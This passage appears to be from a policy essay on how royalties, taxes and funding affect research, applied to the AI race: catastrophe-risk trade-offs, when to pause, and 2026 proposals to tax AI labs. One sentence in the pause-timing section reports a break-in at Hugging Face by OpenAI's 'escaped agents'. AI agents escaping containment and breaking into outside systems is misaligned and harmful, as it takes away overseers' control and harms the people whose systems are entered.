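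American universities have never had a single reform like Norway's, but they give their scientists very different shares of licence income. In *Incentives and invention in universities*, Lach and Schankerman (2008) found that universities with stronger royalty incentives earned more from licences, after allowing for differences such as size, academic quality and research funding. Universities with more inventive scientists might also choose to pay them more, which could produce the same pattern. To reduce this possible bias, they controlled for how much each university had patented before the period they studied. In *Royalty sharing and technology licensing in universities*, which covers 102 universities, they also found that the shares had little to do with most of the university characteristics they could observe.

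The effect was larger at private universities. In the 2003 version of *Incentives and Invention in Universities*, Lach and Schankerman found that a private university that gave its inventors a larger share kept more money itself. Licence income has to respond strongly for this to happen. If, hypothetically, a university raises the inventor's share from 30% to 40%, its own share falls from 70% to 60%, so licence income has to grow by more than a sixth before the university gains. That would require an elasticity above 0.54, which is fairly close to the Norwegian figure.

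Part of the effect came from commercially minded scientists going to the universities that paid best, which helps those universities but may add nothing to the country's research. Scientists also responded when the royalties went to their laboratories instead of to them personally, so some of what looks like a desire for money is a desire to do more research.

### Inventing less, or inventing somewhere else

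Taxes affect far more inventors than university rules do. In *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century* (2021), Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues traced almost three million American inventors through their patents and matched them to state and federal taxes. Their main results cover 1940 to 2000. They compared inventors in the same state and year whose tax rates changed by different amounts, which removes the effect of a local boom or recession. Patent records don't show incomes, so the researchers assumed that the most productive tenth of inventors paid the tax rate of someone at the 90th percentile of income and that the rest paid the rate of a median earner.

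When inventors kept 1% more after personal income tax, they produced about 0.8% more patents, an elasticity of about 0.8. For a whole state, the elasticity was between 0.8 and 1.8, depending on the method. For corporate tax, the state-level elasticity was 1.3 to 2.8. It was only 0.49 for individual inventors who worked for companies, and corporate tax had no clear effect on the output of those who worked alone.

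As an example, suppose a state raises a tax by ten percentage points from its average level in the study.

| | Personal tax, from 34% to 44% | Corporate tax, from 46% to 56% |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in what remains of each extra dollar | 15% | 19% |
| Fall in an inventor's patents | 12% | 10%, company inventors only |
| Fall in the state's patents | 12–26% | 23–44% |

When a state raises taxes, it loses research because its inventors produce less, some leave, and others never come. Akcigit and colleagues add these responses together in a formula. With their estimates, about 86% of the personal tax's effect comes from inventors producing less and 14% from inventors moving. For corporate tax, moving accounts for about 70%, though they conclude that almost all of its effect on states comes from changes of location.

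A national corporate tax should therefore do much less damage than the state figures suggest, because a company can't avoid it by moving from New York to Texas. Akcigit and colleagues found that the response to corporate tax was much smaller for federal taxes, and close to the response of individual inventors. The response to personal tax was about as large as it was for state taxes. Inventors can also move between countries, which the study doesn't cover.

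A higher corporate tax also changes who owns the patents. In the example, companies' share of the state's patents falls by 3 to 12 percentage points. Companies may be inventing less, but some inventors may just be keeping patents in their own names. A study that counted only company patents would treat those inventors' patents as lost research.

There is some reason to doubt the larger state figures. Akcigit and colleagues also found that states with unusually large tax increases had 12% to 15% fewer patents than similar states three or four years later. But the average increase in personal tax was only 2.25 percentage points. For someone paying 34%, that cuts what they keep of each extra dollar by about 3.4%, so the elasticity would have to be around four for tax alone to explain the drop. It seems more likely that something else was going wrong in those states, or that chance played a part,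 than that inventors are so sensitive to tax.

The estimate of 0.8 for individual inventors is more believable because it holds when comparing inventors within the same state and year. But everyone in the data has at least one patent, so the estimate can't show how many people a tax discourages from becoming inventors.

### Why the best inventors might carry on

In *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?* (2019), Bell, Chetty and colleagues studied career choice. They linked American patents to the tax returns of 1.2 million inventors and found very unequal incomes. Between the ages of 40 and 50, the median inventor earned $114,000 a year, while the top 1% earned more than $1.6 million and collected 22% of all inventors' income. The scientists with the most-cited patents earned more than $1 million a year on average.

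Suppose two people could each earn $100,000 in another career, but one would earn $120,000 as an inventor and the other $1 million. A 40% tax on inventors' incomes would leave them with $72,000 and $600,000. The first would choose the other career, but the second, whose work as an inventor matters more, would still earn six times as much by inventing.

Bell and colleagues built a model of this choice. Ability follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few people are far better than everyone else, and an inventor's income is proportional to the value of the inventions. The number of inventors is then proportional to (1 − *t*)<sup>*β*</sup> and the total value of their inventions to (1 − *t*)<sup>*β* − 1</sup>, where *t* is the tax rate and a lower *β* means more inequality. The *β* that fits inventors' actual incomes is 1.26. With that value, a 40% tax reduces the number of inventors by 48%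 but the total value of their inventions by only 12.5%, which is an elasticity of 0.26 with respect to the share of income inventors keep.

This assumes that people know how good they will be. Many don't, since inventors tend to do their most important work around 40, long after they choose a career. When Bell and colleagues assumed that luck caused 90% of the inequality, the effect of a 40% tax depended on how people felt about risk. The tax reduced innovation by 9.4% if each extra dollar mattered less to people as they became richer, but by 70.5% if they cared only about the average payoff. Someone who accepts a small chance of $10 million will probably still accept it at $9 million, because either sum would transform their life. An investor with stakes in hundreds of companies would care much more about the lost $1 million.

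These are predictions from a model, as Bell and colleagues stress, and the model leaves out companies and how hard people work once they become inventors. Akcigit and colleagues measured the output of people who were already inventors, so both could be right. The two still conflict somewhat, because in the tax records higher personal taxes reduced well-cited patents about as much as ordinary ones, whereas the model implies that taxes should reduce the most valuable work least. But "well-cited" meant at least ten citations over three years, which about 42% of inventors achieved. Neither study directly measured how a very large tax would affect the few people at the very top.

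Money may not be the main thing keeping people out of research. Bell and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that children who grow up around inventors are much more likely to become inventors. If women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from rich families, the United States would have four times as many inventors. In the model, introducing twice as many children to invention doubles innovation, because this exposure reaches future star inventors as often as it reaches anyone else, though the gains would take decades to appear.

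### Time to fail

Some of the most productive scientists never compete for a market. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, funds researchers for five years at a time, is lenient at the first review and lets them change direction. The National Institutes of Health, the main government funder, typically gives shorter grants for defined projects and expects results before renewing them.

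Azoulay and his co-authors compared Hughes researchers with similar scientists who had won respected early-career awards but relied on ordinary grants. As a result of their appointments, the Hughes researchers published 39% more papers, and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their work from before the appointment. This is what one would expect if security let them attempt harder problems.

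The Hughes institute chose its researchers for their promise, though, and gave them more money and prestige as well as more time. The economists weighted their comparison group to resemble the Hughes researchers before the appointment, but they couldn't fully separate the effect of patience from the effects of these other advantages. The Hughes scientists also still had rewards to gain from success, including renewal and fame, so the study doesn't show that rewards are unnecessary. But it suggests that a society could get more breakthroughs without making anybody rich, if it was willing to pay for a lot of failures. A company that expects a rival to finish within months can't easily be so patient.

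### What everyone else loses

Even a small loss of research could matter a great deal if the ideas would have benefited everyone. The Stanford economist Charles Jones explores this in *Taxing Top Incomes in a World of Ideas* (2022).

Economists usually calculate the best top tax rate as the one that raises the most revenue from the rich. Above that rate, revenue falls because top earners work less or report less income. Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez put the rate at 73% in *The Case for a Progressive Tax* (2011). Jones adds that if high incomes are the reward for new ideas, taxing those incomes also lowers the wages of people who never pay the top rate.

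Suppose the top tax rate applies to a tenth of national income. Raising it from 50% to 75% would bring in 2.5% of national income if nobody changed their behaviour. But if fewer ideas eventually lowered everyone else's income by 3%, they would lose 2.7% of national income, which is more than the tax could give them.

Jones's full model is more elaborate, but a simplified formula shows how the argument works. The top rate that is best for everyone below the top is

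*t* = (1 − *m* × *i*) / (1 + *a* × *e*)

Here *e* is how strongly top earners' reported income responds to what they keep, and *a* describes how income is spread among them. Diamond and Saez used 0.25 for *e* and 1.5 for *a*. Everyone else's income is *m* times the income that the top rate applies to, and *m* is nine in this example. The new term is *i*, the percentage by which everyone else's income eventually falls when top earners keep 1% less.

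| Everyone else's eventual loss when top earners keep 1% less | Best top tax rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| 0.02% | 60% |
| 0.05% | 40% |
| 0.10% | 7% |
| 0.12% | −6% (a subsidy) |

Jones likewise found that, under extreme assumptions, the middle class would do best if the government subsidised top incomes. The best tax rate falls so quickly because a small percentage loss applies to nine times as much income as the tax does.

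The best top tax rate therefore depends heavily on the elasticity of innovation. Suppose that 1% more research eventually raises everyone's income by 0.2%, and that all research depends on top incomes. With the elasticity of 0.26 from Bell and colleagues' model, the best top tax rate is 39%. With Akcigit and colleagues' figure of 0.8, the best policy is a 32% subsidy.

That second assumption is much too strong. Many researchers earn ordinary salaries or work on public grants, and many top incomes come from property, finance or inheritance and reward no new idea. Jones's argument also applies to ideas that the government can't subsidise directly, such as a new way to run a shop. Where the government can fund research directly, it can tax successful inventors more heavily without losing as much research. If hurried research endangers other people, *i* could even be negative, and at −0.02% the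 best top tax rate would rise to 86%.

### Researchers and investors at a frontier lab

These studies cover people who earn far less than the top AI researchers. A top 1% inventor in Bell and colleagues' data earned $1.6 million a year, while Meta's reported offer to Matt Deitke averaged $62.5 million a year. Halving what researchers keep would reduce research by 16% if the elasticity is 0.26 and by 43% if it is 0.8, but there is little reason to think either elasticity holds for people this rich. After a 90% tax, Deitke would still have had more than $6 million a year, about nine times the top pay in the field around 2023, so it seems unlikely that the tax would have made him leave AI research.

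Much of this pay probably buys no additional research. Bell and colleagues cite Paul Romer's argument that if the number of researchers is fixed, spending more on research may just raise their wages. Labs often hire researchers away from one another, as DeepSeek's rivals did. Higher pay should attract more students to the field, but they will take years to train. Very large payments could reduce research, since someone with $44 million of Anthropic shares, the average for its staff, can afford to retire.

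Two findings by Akcigit and colleagues also point toward a weaker response. Taxes affected inventors less after 1970 than before, and less in places where many others worked in the same field. AI researchers are about as clustered as any inventors have ever been. But the case of the Norwegian professors suggests that researchers might react badly to a rule that took away control over their work, even if they remained well paid.

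A researcher may keep working for love of the work, but an investor can put the same money into property or government bonds, and AI labs need a great deal of money for computing power. Suppose a lab needs $10 billion, and its investors have a one in five chance of winning a market worth $75 billion to them and will otherwise lose everything. The average payoff is $15 billion, so the investment is attractive. If the government takes half of the winner's $65 billion profit and gives the losers nothing back, the average payoff falls to $8.5 billion, which is less than the investment. The investors stay away, and the lab can't buy the computing power it needs, even if its researchers would have been happy to continue.

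In this example the investors withdraw once the tax exceeds about 38%. If their chance of winning were one in two, they would tolerate a tax of almost 85%. So there may be no single elasticity for investors in AI. A tax could reduce research very little up to some level and a great deal beyond it. That level depends on how optimistic investors are, which can change within weeks. Akcigit and colleagues also point out that a corporate tax need not discourage research at all if companies can deduct everything they put into it, though they add that this doesn't hold when a company can't easily borrow and relies on its own profits.

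As AI does more of the research, how investors respond to lower earnings matters more, and how researchers respond matters less. An AI agent won't work less because its inventor keeps less after tax, but somebody has to pay for the computing power it needs.

A sudden loss of computing power may only delay discoveries. In Gan's model of the race, computing power doubles every six months, so a lab that lost 30% of it would be back where it started in about three months. A lasting fall in investment would cause a much longer delay. If computing power doubled only every nine months, it would grow 16-fold in three years instead of 64-fold, and labs would take four and a half years to reach the level they would otherwise have reached in three.

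## When would slower AI progress be worth its cost?

If a society slowed AI research, it would wait longer for new medicines, higher incomes and scientific knowledge, but it might lower the chance of catastrophe and give people more time to adapt to what AI can already do. Several economists and philosophers have tried to weigh these effects, and their answers range from launching at once to waiting for decades.

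### Growth and a chance of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) considers an advanced AI that would raise economic growth to 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but would carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use. He asks how many years people should be willing to use it.

It depends partly on what life is worth compared with what people consume. Americans consume about $40,000 each a year, and economists typically value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times as much. A 1% chance of losing that is worth about 6% of consumption, less than the 10% that growth adds, so people should use the AI. But as they grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when

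value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

With these numbers, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called *γ* (gamma). If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. If it is 2, each doubling improves life half as much as the one before, and if it is 3, a quarter as much.

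| *γ* | Years of AI-driven growth | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side of the equation falls to five. Life is already worth more than that, so people shouldn't use the AI at all, whatever their *γ*. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", so the table mainly shows how much the answer depends on them. He favours a *γ* above 1, because with a *γ* of 1 people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption.

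### Why longer lives change the answer

AI might also cure diseases. In a second model by Jones, society takes the whole risk at the outset and then enjoys the benefits if it survives. The case where *γ* is 2 is simple enough to work out by hand.

On a scale where a year of an average American's life is now worth 6, no amount of consumption can make it worth more than 7. Let *g* be the growth rate and *d* the rate at which future years lose weight. Jones sets *d* at 2%, made up of 1% for discounting the future and 1% for the share of people who die each year. The whole future is then worth

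7/*d* − 1/(*d* + *g*)

The second term is what people lose by not being infinitely rich, and it shrinks as growth speeds up. Without AI, growth is 2% and the future is worth 350 − 25, or 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, the future is worth 341.7. Society should take the gamble if the chance of extinction is below 1 − 325/341.7, which is 4.9%.

| Future | Worth | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
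| No AI, 2% growth | 325 | |
| AI, 10% growth | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| AI, infinite consumption at once | 350 | 7.1% |
| AI, 10% growth and half as many deaths each year | 458 | 29% |

In Jones's model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. This is worth far more than infinite wealth because extra consumption soon makes little difference, while an extra year of life counts in full. Part of the gain comes from a larger population, since Jones holds the birth rate fixed. With a *γ* of 3, longer lives raise the acceptable risk from 1.9% to 26.5%.

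Giving future years more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk from AI, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. In Jones's calculations, it lowers the risk worth accepting in exchange for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI does.

Lost medical progress is therefore a strong reason to hurry, while lost economic growth is a fairly weak one. A policy that slowed development of the most capable general models but didn't restrict medical research might keep most of the benefit, unless the cures depend on those models.

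Even a 29% threshold isn't an argument for going at full speed, because Jones compares using AI with never using it. He notes that it may be best to wait while safety research can still lower the risk. Someone who would accept a 29% chance of extinction should still prefer to wait a year if that would lower the chance to 10%.

### Harms that people discover by using AI

In Jones's model, society knows the risk when it decides. In practice, people will discover many of AI's harms only by using it, and some will be hard to undo. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology that many sectors could adopt while society learns how harmful it is. They find that society should adopt it slowly at first and faster later.

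As an invented example, suppose that using AI everywhere would be worth $1 trillion in the first year but had a 10% chance of causing $30 trillion of lasting harm. Any harm would be proportional to use, and after a year people would know whether the danger was real. If they used AI in only a tenth of the economy that year, they would give up $900 billion but avoid an expected $2.7 trillion of harm.

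According to *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, society should adopt a transformative technology more slowly when its productivity grows faster, provided that the harm is large and grows in proportion. If AI in the example improved so quickly that the lasting harm would be $60 trillion, the year of restraint would avoid $5.4 trillion in harm and still cost only $900 billion.

Companies have too little reason to wait, because they bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation that could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. They find that a single rule for all sectors helps but is generally not enough. Cutting the labs' rewards would be that kind of rule, since it would slow AI for hospitals along with AI for propaganda.

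The argument for gradual adoption is weaker where people can easily reverse their choices. A society that can withdraw a bad product doesn't lose much by trying it. And if people can discover a harm only by using AI, they will discover it sooner by adopting AI sooner.

### The people who would die waiting

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how long people alive today should wait for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) if it could cure ageing. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

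Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if everyone's death rate fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching it would lengthen the average life unless the chance of it killing everyone was above 97%. If it added only 20 years of life, the cutoff would be 33%.

The case for launching immediately is much weaker if waiting makes the launch safer. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if people launched today and *r* the rate at which safety work lowers it. The yearly death rate is *m*<sub>0</sub> before a successful launch (1/40) and *m*<sub>1</sub> after it (1/1,400). The best wait in years is

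(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

or no wait at all if this is negative. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the results for a range of risks, including these:

| Yearly fall in the risk | 1% risk today | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
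| 10% | No wait | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | No wait | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | No wait | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

In Bostrom's simplified model, 2.5% of people die every year. Delaying AI by another year is then worthwhile, roughly speaking, if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 2.4 percentage points, because about that share of people would die during the year who could otherwise have lived. But the model's death rate is too high for the near future, since most of today's population will die decades from now. About 170,000 people actually die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. At that rate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.7 points. If safety work lowers the risk by 10% a year, some delay is worthwhile when the risk is above 6%, instead of 19% at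 the model's death rate.

The larger dispute is about whether to count future generations. Bostrom considers only people alive today and says that he leaves future generations for other work. For someone who cares mainly about humanity's long future, a year's delay does little harm apart from the chance that something else destroys humanity first. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs AI's danger against such background risks. If the background risk were 0.1% a year, waiting would be worthwhile whenever it lowered AI's risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for each year of delay.

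In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the acceleration he thinks Bostrom favours "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that ordinary people also want the world not to end, and that counting life-years leaves this out. Defenders replied that voters and governments usually care even less about people who don't exist yet. This reply describes how societies decide now without showing that they should decide that way.

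### When a month of delay adds danger

Bostrom puts all of AI's danger at the moment of launch. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, spreads it over the 18-month takeoff period in his race model and divides it into state hazard and step hazard. State hazard builds up every month that a capable model stays in use. Step hazard comes with each move to a stronger model and depends on how far capability rises, not how fast.

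A slower lab takes the same steps over more months. Its step hazard stays the same and its state hazard increases, so delay by itself makes things worse. It helps only if safety researchers use the extra time to learn something that makes later models safer. For a short pause, the hazard that each month removes is

(monthly growth in safety knowledge × hazard still ahead) − hazard of standing still

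Gan assumes that a month of ordinary safety research removes about 8% of all later hazard. A pause therefore helps a lot at the start of the takeoff period, when the current model is fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead. Near the end, a pause would help less because the lab would have a very dangerous model while it waited, and little later hazard would remain for the research to reduce. The table applies Gan's formula at four dates, with 1% meaning 0.01 of cumulative hazard.

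| Month when the pause begins | Hazard added by waiting a month | Net hazard removed | Net hazard removed if safety research is a quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| 12 | 1.8% | 8.8% | 0.9% |
| 15 | 5.1% | 3.9% | −2.9% |
| 17 | 18.3% | −12.6% | −16.9% |

Under Gan's assumptions, a pause stops being useful shortly before month 16. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, a pause stops being useful before month 15. Nobody has measured this productivity. Gan chose a value at which a year-long pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. That figure is based on the AI Futures Project's judgment of what government risk limits could achieve.

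A steady slowdown is riskier than an early pause because it also lengthens the time the lab spends with its most dangerous models. In the race model, Gan finds that slower research only adds to the danger if a year's pause would lower the chance of catastrophe no further than about 49%. That would be the case if safety research were about a quarter less productive than he assumes. If safety research achieves nothing, a limit on research that delays the end of the takeoff period by a year raises the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points.

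Smaller financial rewards would probably slow AI labs at every stage, not just when slowing down would help most. They might still make labs more willing to pause when they see a danger, since the labs would lose less by pausing.

Gan and Bostrom disagree about when to pause. Bostrom recommends moving quickly until superintelligence is possible, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can learn most from the actual system. Gan finds that an early pause is best unless stronger models make safety research much more productive and early lessons also become outdated. Even if safety research becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to begin a 12-month pause is about month nine, and waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe by only three more percentage points.

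They disagree mainly about whether a finished model is dangerous before its release. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents suggests that keeping a model inside a lab doesn't fully contain the danger, so a long pause just before release looks less attractive.

### What customers would lose

Gan also estimates what AI's users would lose from careful timing. He considers a government that promises to keep the monthly risk below about 1.6% per company and to delay no advance by more than a year. A lab could meet both limits by spending some months on safety research alone and then following its original schedule. Because a lab's computing power quadruples in a year, research that takes half of it now would take only an eighth a year later.

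If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the version with the smallest loss to customers starts with 7.5 months of safety research. Under this version, customers lose 4.1% of the value they would have got from AI over five years, but about half of the value over the first two years. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%.

If safety research is less productive, customers lose more for the same protection. At 69% of the assumed productivity, a lab can still keep both promises, but its customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the five-year value. Below 57%, no policy can keep both promises. None of these losses includes deaths that earlier medicines could have prevented.

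### Rivals and side effects

The one-year limit comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long a foreign rival would need to catch up if the leading country's labs stopped. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, his version of the risk limit would delay the leaders by 25 months. If it were a quarter as productive, the delay would be 52 months. A rival could overtake them long before either delay ended, and if that rival were less careful, the delay could leave everyone in more danger.

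Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. Research might move into secret or military programmes. Computing power might pile up unused and then allow a sudden jump in capability. A temporary pause might become permanent, so nobody ever gets the benefits. He thinks a pause by a leading company is less risky, because it ends when a competitor catches up, though he thinks current leads are only a few months long.

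Restraint can also stop useful work that nobody meant to discourage. Joshua Gans (2024) cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after more companies risked being held liable for faulty products. A smaller reward for AI would likewise affect researchers working on safety and medicine, unless the government paid for their work in some other way. If safety research slowed as much as everything else, the delay would lose most of its value.

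### If catastrophe is very unlikely

Estimates of the danger vary widely, so many readers will find all these scenarios far too gloomy. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% or less shouldn't support a general slowdown for the sake of people alive today, unless it was very short and very effective. A 1% risk is below Jones's cutoff even when *γ* is 3 and AI doesn't lengthen lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 1% risk justifies waiting only when safety work removes 99% of the danger in a year, and then for less than two months.

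Gan's cheapest plan is nearly an exception. If it reduced a 1% risk in the same proportion as it reduces the 75% risk, it would remove about 0.89 percentage points. Deaths during the 7.5-month wait would offset about 0.4 points of that at today's death rate, but 1.5 points at the rate in Bostrom's model, which is more than the plan removes. So the plan might be worthwhile at today's death rate, but only if a few months of safety research could remove close to half the danger or more.

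Future generations are a better reason for such a reader to accept delay, because even a small chance of losing all of them could outweigh a few years of slower progress. A reader who isn't moved by that concern should prefer measures that cause little delay, such as testing models before release or moving some computing power from customers to safety research. Acemoglu and Lensman's argument still applies, because it doesn't require a risk of extinction. A society could let AI research run at full speed and still be slow to use AI in elections or power grids, where mistakes would be hard to undo.

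## Can taxes or profit caps shrink the reward for winning?

Many lawmakers already want to tax AI labs, but most such taxes would do little to slow the race. Labs hurry because winning is worth more than losing, and a tax that takes the same fraction from winners and losers leaves labs just as eager to win.

### Taxing the gap

In the race model, each of *N* labs accepts another month of delay only if the month removes at least *Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p* of hazard. Taxes can lower this hurdle by lowering *p*, the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Gan defines it as

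*p* = *W* / (*W* + *N* × *B*)

where *W* is the prize and *B* is what each lab is worth without it. In his main case there are three labs and the prize is worth three times *B*, so *p* is one half.

Gan doesn't model taxes. The table below is a calculation from his formula, and its last two columns come from his results for labs that face about the same hurdle.

| Tax | *p* | Hurdle for a month's delay | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
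|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or any flat tax on all of a lab's value | 0.50 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 60% of the prize | 0.29 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| Two-thirds of the prize | 0.25 | 4.5% | 8.4% | 49% |
| 85% of the prize | 0.13 | 2.7% | 3% | 33% |
| All of the prize | 0 | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Half of ordinary value, none of the prize | 0.67 | 10.8% | 95% | 81% |

A flat tax doesn't change a lab's incentive to race, because a lab that keeps half of everything has half as much to win and half as much to lose in a catastrophe. A tax on ordinary value alone makes the race worse, because it leaves a losing lab with less to protect.

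A tax can't target the prize directly, but it can apply to value above a threshold. Ideally, the threshold would be what a losing lab is worth. A two-thirds tax above that level gives the 4.5% hurdle in the table. If the government sets the threshold at half that level, losing labs pay too and the hurdle is 5.8%. If it sets the threshold at twice that level, much of the prize goes untaxed and the hurdle is 6.1%. A rough guess would still help somewhat, but the government would have to make it before anyone knew what winning was worth.

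### Investors, refunds and surprises

The formula also leaves out the investors who pay for the computers. Even a flat tax could slow AI by driving them away, but safety research would then lose funding too.

A tax on winners would deter less investment if the government also refunded part of the losers' losses. In the earlier example of a $10 billion investment with a one in five chance of success, a 50% tax on the winner's profit drove investors away. Refunding half of what losers lost would raise the average payoff from $8.5 billion to $12.5 billion, and investors would return. Refunds would also narrow the gap between winning and losing, which is the purpose of the tax. They would be politically difficult, because the government would be sending billions of dollars to the owners of failed AI companies.

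For a tax to slow the race, labs also have to expect it. In 1997 the British government imposed a one-off windfall tax on utilities that earlier governments had privatised, and raised about £5 billion. The companies had already made their money, so the tax couldn't change how they had made it. A surprise tax on the winner of the AI race would likewise raise revenue without having slowed anybody down. A government would have to announce the tax in advance and convince labs that its successors would still collect it.

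### What lawmakers want to tax

Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator lists the options in *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026). Ten apply to data centres, two to chips, three to data, ten to AI companies and their products, and four to employers who automate work. The other five are general reforms, such as higher taxes on capital gains. Only two, a windfall profits tax and public ownership, are aimed at AI companies' exceptional gains, though higher taxes on corporate income, capital gains and wealth would also reach some of those gains.

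The main proposals before Congress in 2026 have other purposes.

| What the government would tax | Example | Main purpose | Likely effect on the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits | Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund (one option) | Workers and infrastructure | Weaker, if only high profits are taxed |
| Revenue | Senator Ron Wyden's tax on data centres' receipts | Displaced workers | Little, or slightly stronger |
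| Tokens | Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Job programmes | Little, or slightly stronger |
| Electricity for computing | Representative Andrea Salinas's data centre tax | Local costs | Almost none |
| Shares | Senator Bernie Sanders's sovereign wealth fund | Public ownership | Depends on how the public votes its shares |

A tax on high profits comes closest to taxing the reward for winning. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, write that a windfall tax wouldn't discourage the use of AI, because taxing a true windfall leaves the investment behind it intact. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) likewise says that such taxes usually don't correct harmful behaviour. This is right for a company that gets lucky, but less so for a race, where part of the winner's windfall comes from its rivals and the hope of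 taking it makes labs hurry. A windfall tax could therefore reduce the harm from racing even if it were meant only to raise revenue.

AI developers don't have much profit to tax yet. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Gordon and Patel add that windfalls are hard to capture under the present tax system and that substantial revenue may be years away. The delay is a bigger problem for raising revenue than for slowing the race, because investors who expected a future tax would pay less for the shares today.

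Revenue is easier to measure than profit, but a revenue tax hurts weak companies most. Suppose a losing lab would make $10 billion in profit on $100 billion in sales, and the winner $40 billion on $200 billion. A 5% tax on sales would take half of the loser's profit but only a quarter of the winner's. If we measure the labs' value by their profits, *p* rises from 0.50 to 0.63 and the hurdle from 8.3% to 10.1%. Labs would pass some of the tax on to their customers, which would reduce this effect, but a revenue tax could easily make the race slightly worse.

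The same is true of a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write and that labs usually charge for. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* says Casar's bill would link the rate to unemployment, so the tax would rise when people lost jobs, not when AI became more dangerous. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, favour token taxes partly because governments could enforce them through existing ways of monitoring computing power. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports that Amodei has proposed one too. But many customers are businesses, and a tax on what they buy makes their own products more expensive. Brookings' *Future tax policy* (2026) therefore recommends distinguishing AI services that people consume from AI that companies use to produce something else.

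To matter, a tax on electricity would have to be far larger than the one Salinas proposes. That tax would charge large data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour, and Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year. A data centre that drew a full gigawatt all year would owe about $88 million, which is roughly half a day of Anthropic's revenue.

A tax on the computing power that labs use for research could slow them directly by making it more expensive to move fast. Gan's formula implies that, to slow three labs as much as the two-thirds tax on the prize would, the government would have to charge each lab about 1.25% of everything it had at stake for each month it saved. A lab worth $1.5 trillion would owe around $19 billion for each month. Nobody in Congress is proposing anything close to this.

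The right charge also depends on the size of the danger, which Faivre and Cen call inherently speculative. Labs could respond by finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, an objection Gordon and Patel make to taxes on training. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the technology policy institute ITIF, opposes any tax on computing power.

Congress could also stop subsidising AI companies. According to Ramzanali, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Senator Mark Warner's bill would stop data centres from deducting the full cost of equipment at once, and Wyden would also remove other tax incentives. Leddy quotes Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute, who wants to end the subsidies because he expects companies to build the data centres without them. If he is right, ending the subsidies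 would barely slow AI, but it would still be worth doing because it would save public money.

Taxes have one practical advantage over most other ways of governing AI in the United States. Faivre and Cen point out that the Senate can pass tax legislation by a simple majority, whereas other bills often need 60 of 100 votes.

### Half of every large AI company

Sanders introduced the most ambitious proposal, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on June 18, 2026. It would require AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales to hand over half of their shares within 90 days. Younger companies would have to do the same once their sales reached that level. The law professors Sarah Polcz and Jeremy Bearer-Friend defend this approach in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (2026), calling a tax the best way to make the public a co-owner of AI.

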